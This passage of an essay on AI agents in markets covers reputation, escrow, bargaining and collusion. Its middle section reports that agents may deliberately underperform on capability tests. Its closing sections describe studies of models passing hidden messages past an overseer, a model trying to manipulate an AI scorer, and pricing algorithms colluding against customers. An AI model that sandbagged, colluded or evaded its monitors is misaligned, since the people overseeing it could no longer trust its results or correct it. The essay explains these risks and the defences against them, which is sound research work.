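Another approach is to ignore strangers' reviews. *Anduin*, by Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at the payments company Circle (2026), calculates ratings from chains of payments that lead back to businesses the buyer already trusts. It uses records of 66 million payments by AI agents, averaging about nine cents each. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of the targeted buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method based on similarities between buyers. But an honest newcomer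 with no connection to businesses that buyers already trust may struggle to find its first customers.

An agent can also keep its name while its owner changes the model behind it. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that classical reputation systems don't directly address such replacements. One model's good record may be weak evidence of how its successor will behave, so buyers need to know which version earned the record as well as who is responsible for the agent.

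### When partners are unequal

Even if names are permanent, a weaker agent may do best to avoid a much stronger one. When ordinary players avoid smart ones in Dai's game, both get 0 from meetings that could have given them 2 each.

The stronger agent may know more about what it is selling. Hammond and colleagues cite the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Suppose a capable agent sells data that a weaker one can't evaluate. Half of the data sets are worth 10 to the buyer and 7 to the seller, and the rest are worthless. The buyer would pay at most 5 for one chosen at random, but at that price the seller would keep the good ones. The buyer realises this and buys nothing, so the two agents miss out on a combined gain of 3 on every good data set. An independent tester could solve the problem, because the buyer would only need to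 trust the tester.

Limiting how much a buyer can lose also makes exclusion less likely. *AgentValve* points out that a reputation score doesn't limit losses by itself. A marketplace could use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until someone confirms that the work is acceptable. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, an escrow standard proposed in February 2026.

Escrow could give ordinary players a reason to stop shunning smart ones without making the deal fair. Suppose it changed the payoff for cooperating alone in Dai's game from −10 to −1. An ordinary player would then average 0.5 against smart players, so he would do better to trust them than to shun them. But the smart players would still average 2.5 by exploiting him in private.

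People may not avoid AI agents just because the agents are capable. Dai's ordinary players have no record of what a smart player did in private, but buyers could check an AI agent's logs or test a copy of it. Buyers are more likely to judge agents by capability alone if they can't make these checks or can't understand the results. People who can't afford an agent to represent them might then avoid markets where everyone else has one.

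If customers are wary of capable agents, sellers have a reason to make theirs seem less capable. Seeman argues that people, too, sometimes signal less ability than they have so that others expect less of them. An agent could deliberately do badly on a capability test, so a low score wouldn't prove that it was safe to deal with.

Capable agents might also exclude weaker ones, preferring to deal with each other because they expect weaker partners to make mistakes. In Lambrecht and colleagues' experiment, only the more able students clearly became less cooperative when they could see the scores.

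### Could more capable agents reach better agreements?

Hammond and colleagues also describe how AI could help people resolve conflicts. Capable agents could consider many more possible agreements than people can, check that everyone keeps to them, and act as mediators. They could also carry out contracts with complicated conditions, such as a price that changes with the delivery time and the weather.

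But capable agents can still disagree about what is fair. Suppose two agents have 100 hours of computing time to divide, and one of them can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each agent 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, so the agent limited to 50 hours gets about 33 and the other about 67. If each insists on the rule that favours it, they demand about 117 hours in total and reach no deal. Baumann points out that such disagreements can arise even when everyone knows all the payoffs.

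Private information can also prevent a deal. Suppose a seller has an item that it doesn't value itself. The item is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4 to the buyer, and only the buyer knows which. If the seller can make just one final offer, asking for 10 brings in 5 on average, while asking for 4 brings in 4. The seller therefore asks for 10, and half the time there is no sale, although both could have gained from one. Better calculation won't help, because the seller is already making the best offer it can. Hammond and colleagues therefore doubt that general advances in AI will solve such problems by default.

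Verification could help here. If a buyer's agent could prove that its value was only 4, the seller could safely lower the price. A buyer with a value of 10 couldn't provide the same proof, so the seller would know to ask for 10. More deals would go through, but a seller able to inspect its buyers could take nearly all the gains.

Outside incentives might also help agents cooperate. In Baumann's simulations, a planning agent gave other learning agents extra rewards and penalties for their choices. They learned to cooperate in simple two-player games where they would usually have learned to defect. In some games they kept cooperating after he switched the planner off, but in others cooperation depended on continued intervention. His results in more complex games were mixed.

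### Cooperation at other people's expense

Two petrol stations that both keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, at their customers' expense. Lasting identities, public records and the threat of retaliation help them keep prices high, just as they help honest traders cooperate. Agents that react quickly may find this kind of collusion particularly easy, because a rival can respond to a price cut before the cut attracts many customers.

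German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations, and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. This suggests that the algorithms learned not to undercut each other, which they could do without anyone telling them to collude.

Private deals can help customers in this case. If a station can offer secret discounts, its rival can't easily detect and punish them, so it's harder for the stations to keep prices high. A marketplace could hide the details of individual deals from competing sellers while letting a regulator see them all.

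Collusion is also a danger when one AI system supervises another. Using the same model for both jobs may make it easier for the two systems to cooperate against the people relying on the supervisor. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26 per cent of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5. Both models are old, but the more capable one was harder to supervise, even for an overseer that was just as capable.

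Agents may also try to manipulate their supervisors. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents that described ways to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get high scores. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases when told the scorer was another language model, but never when told the scorer was a person.

Researchers have begun to work on these problems. *Colosseum* (2026) is about auditing groups of agents for collusion, and *PROVE* (2026) is about training language models not to collude over long periods. Designers could also have people recheck a random sample of the work that AI supervisors approve, chosen only after the supervisors have decided. A supervisor would then risk discovery each time it approved bad work, as long as the checkers could recognise the problem.
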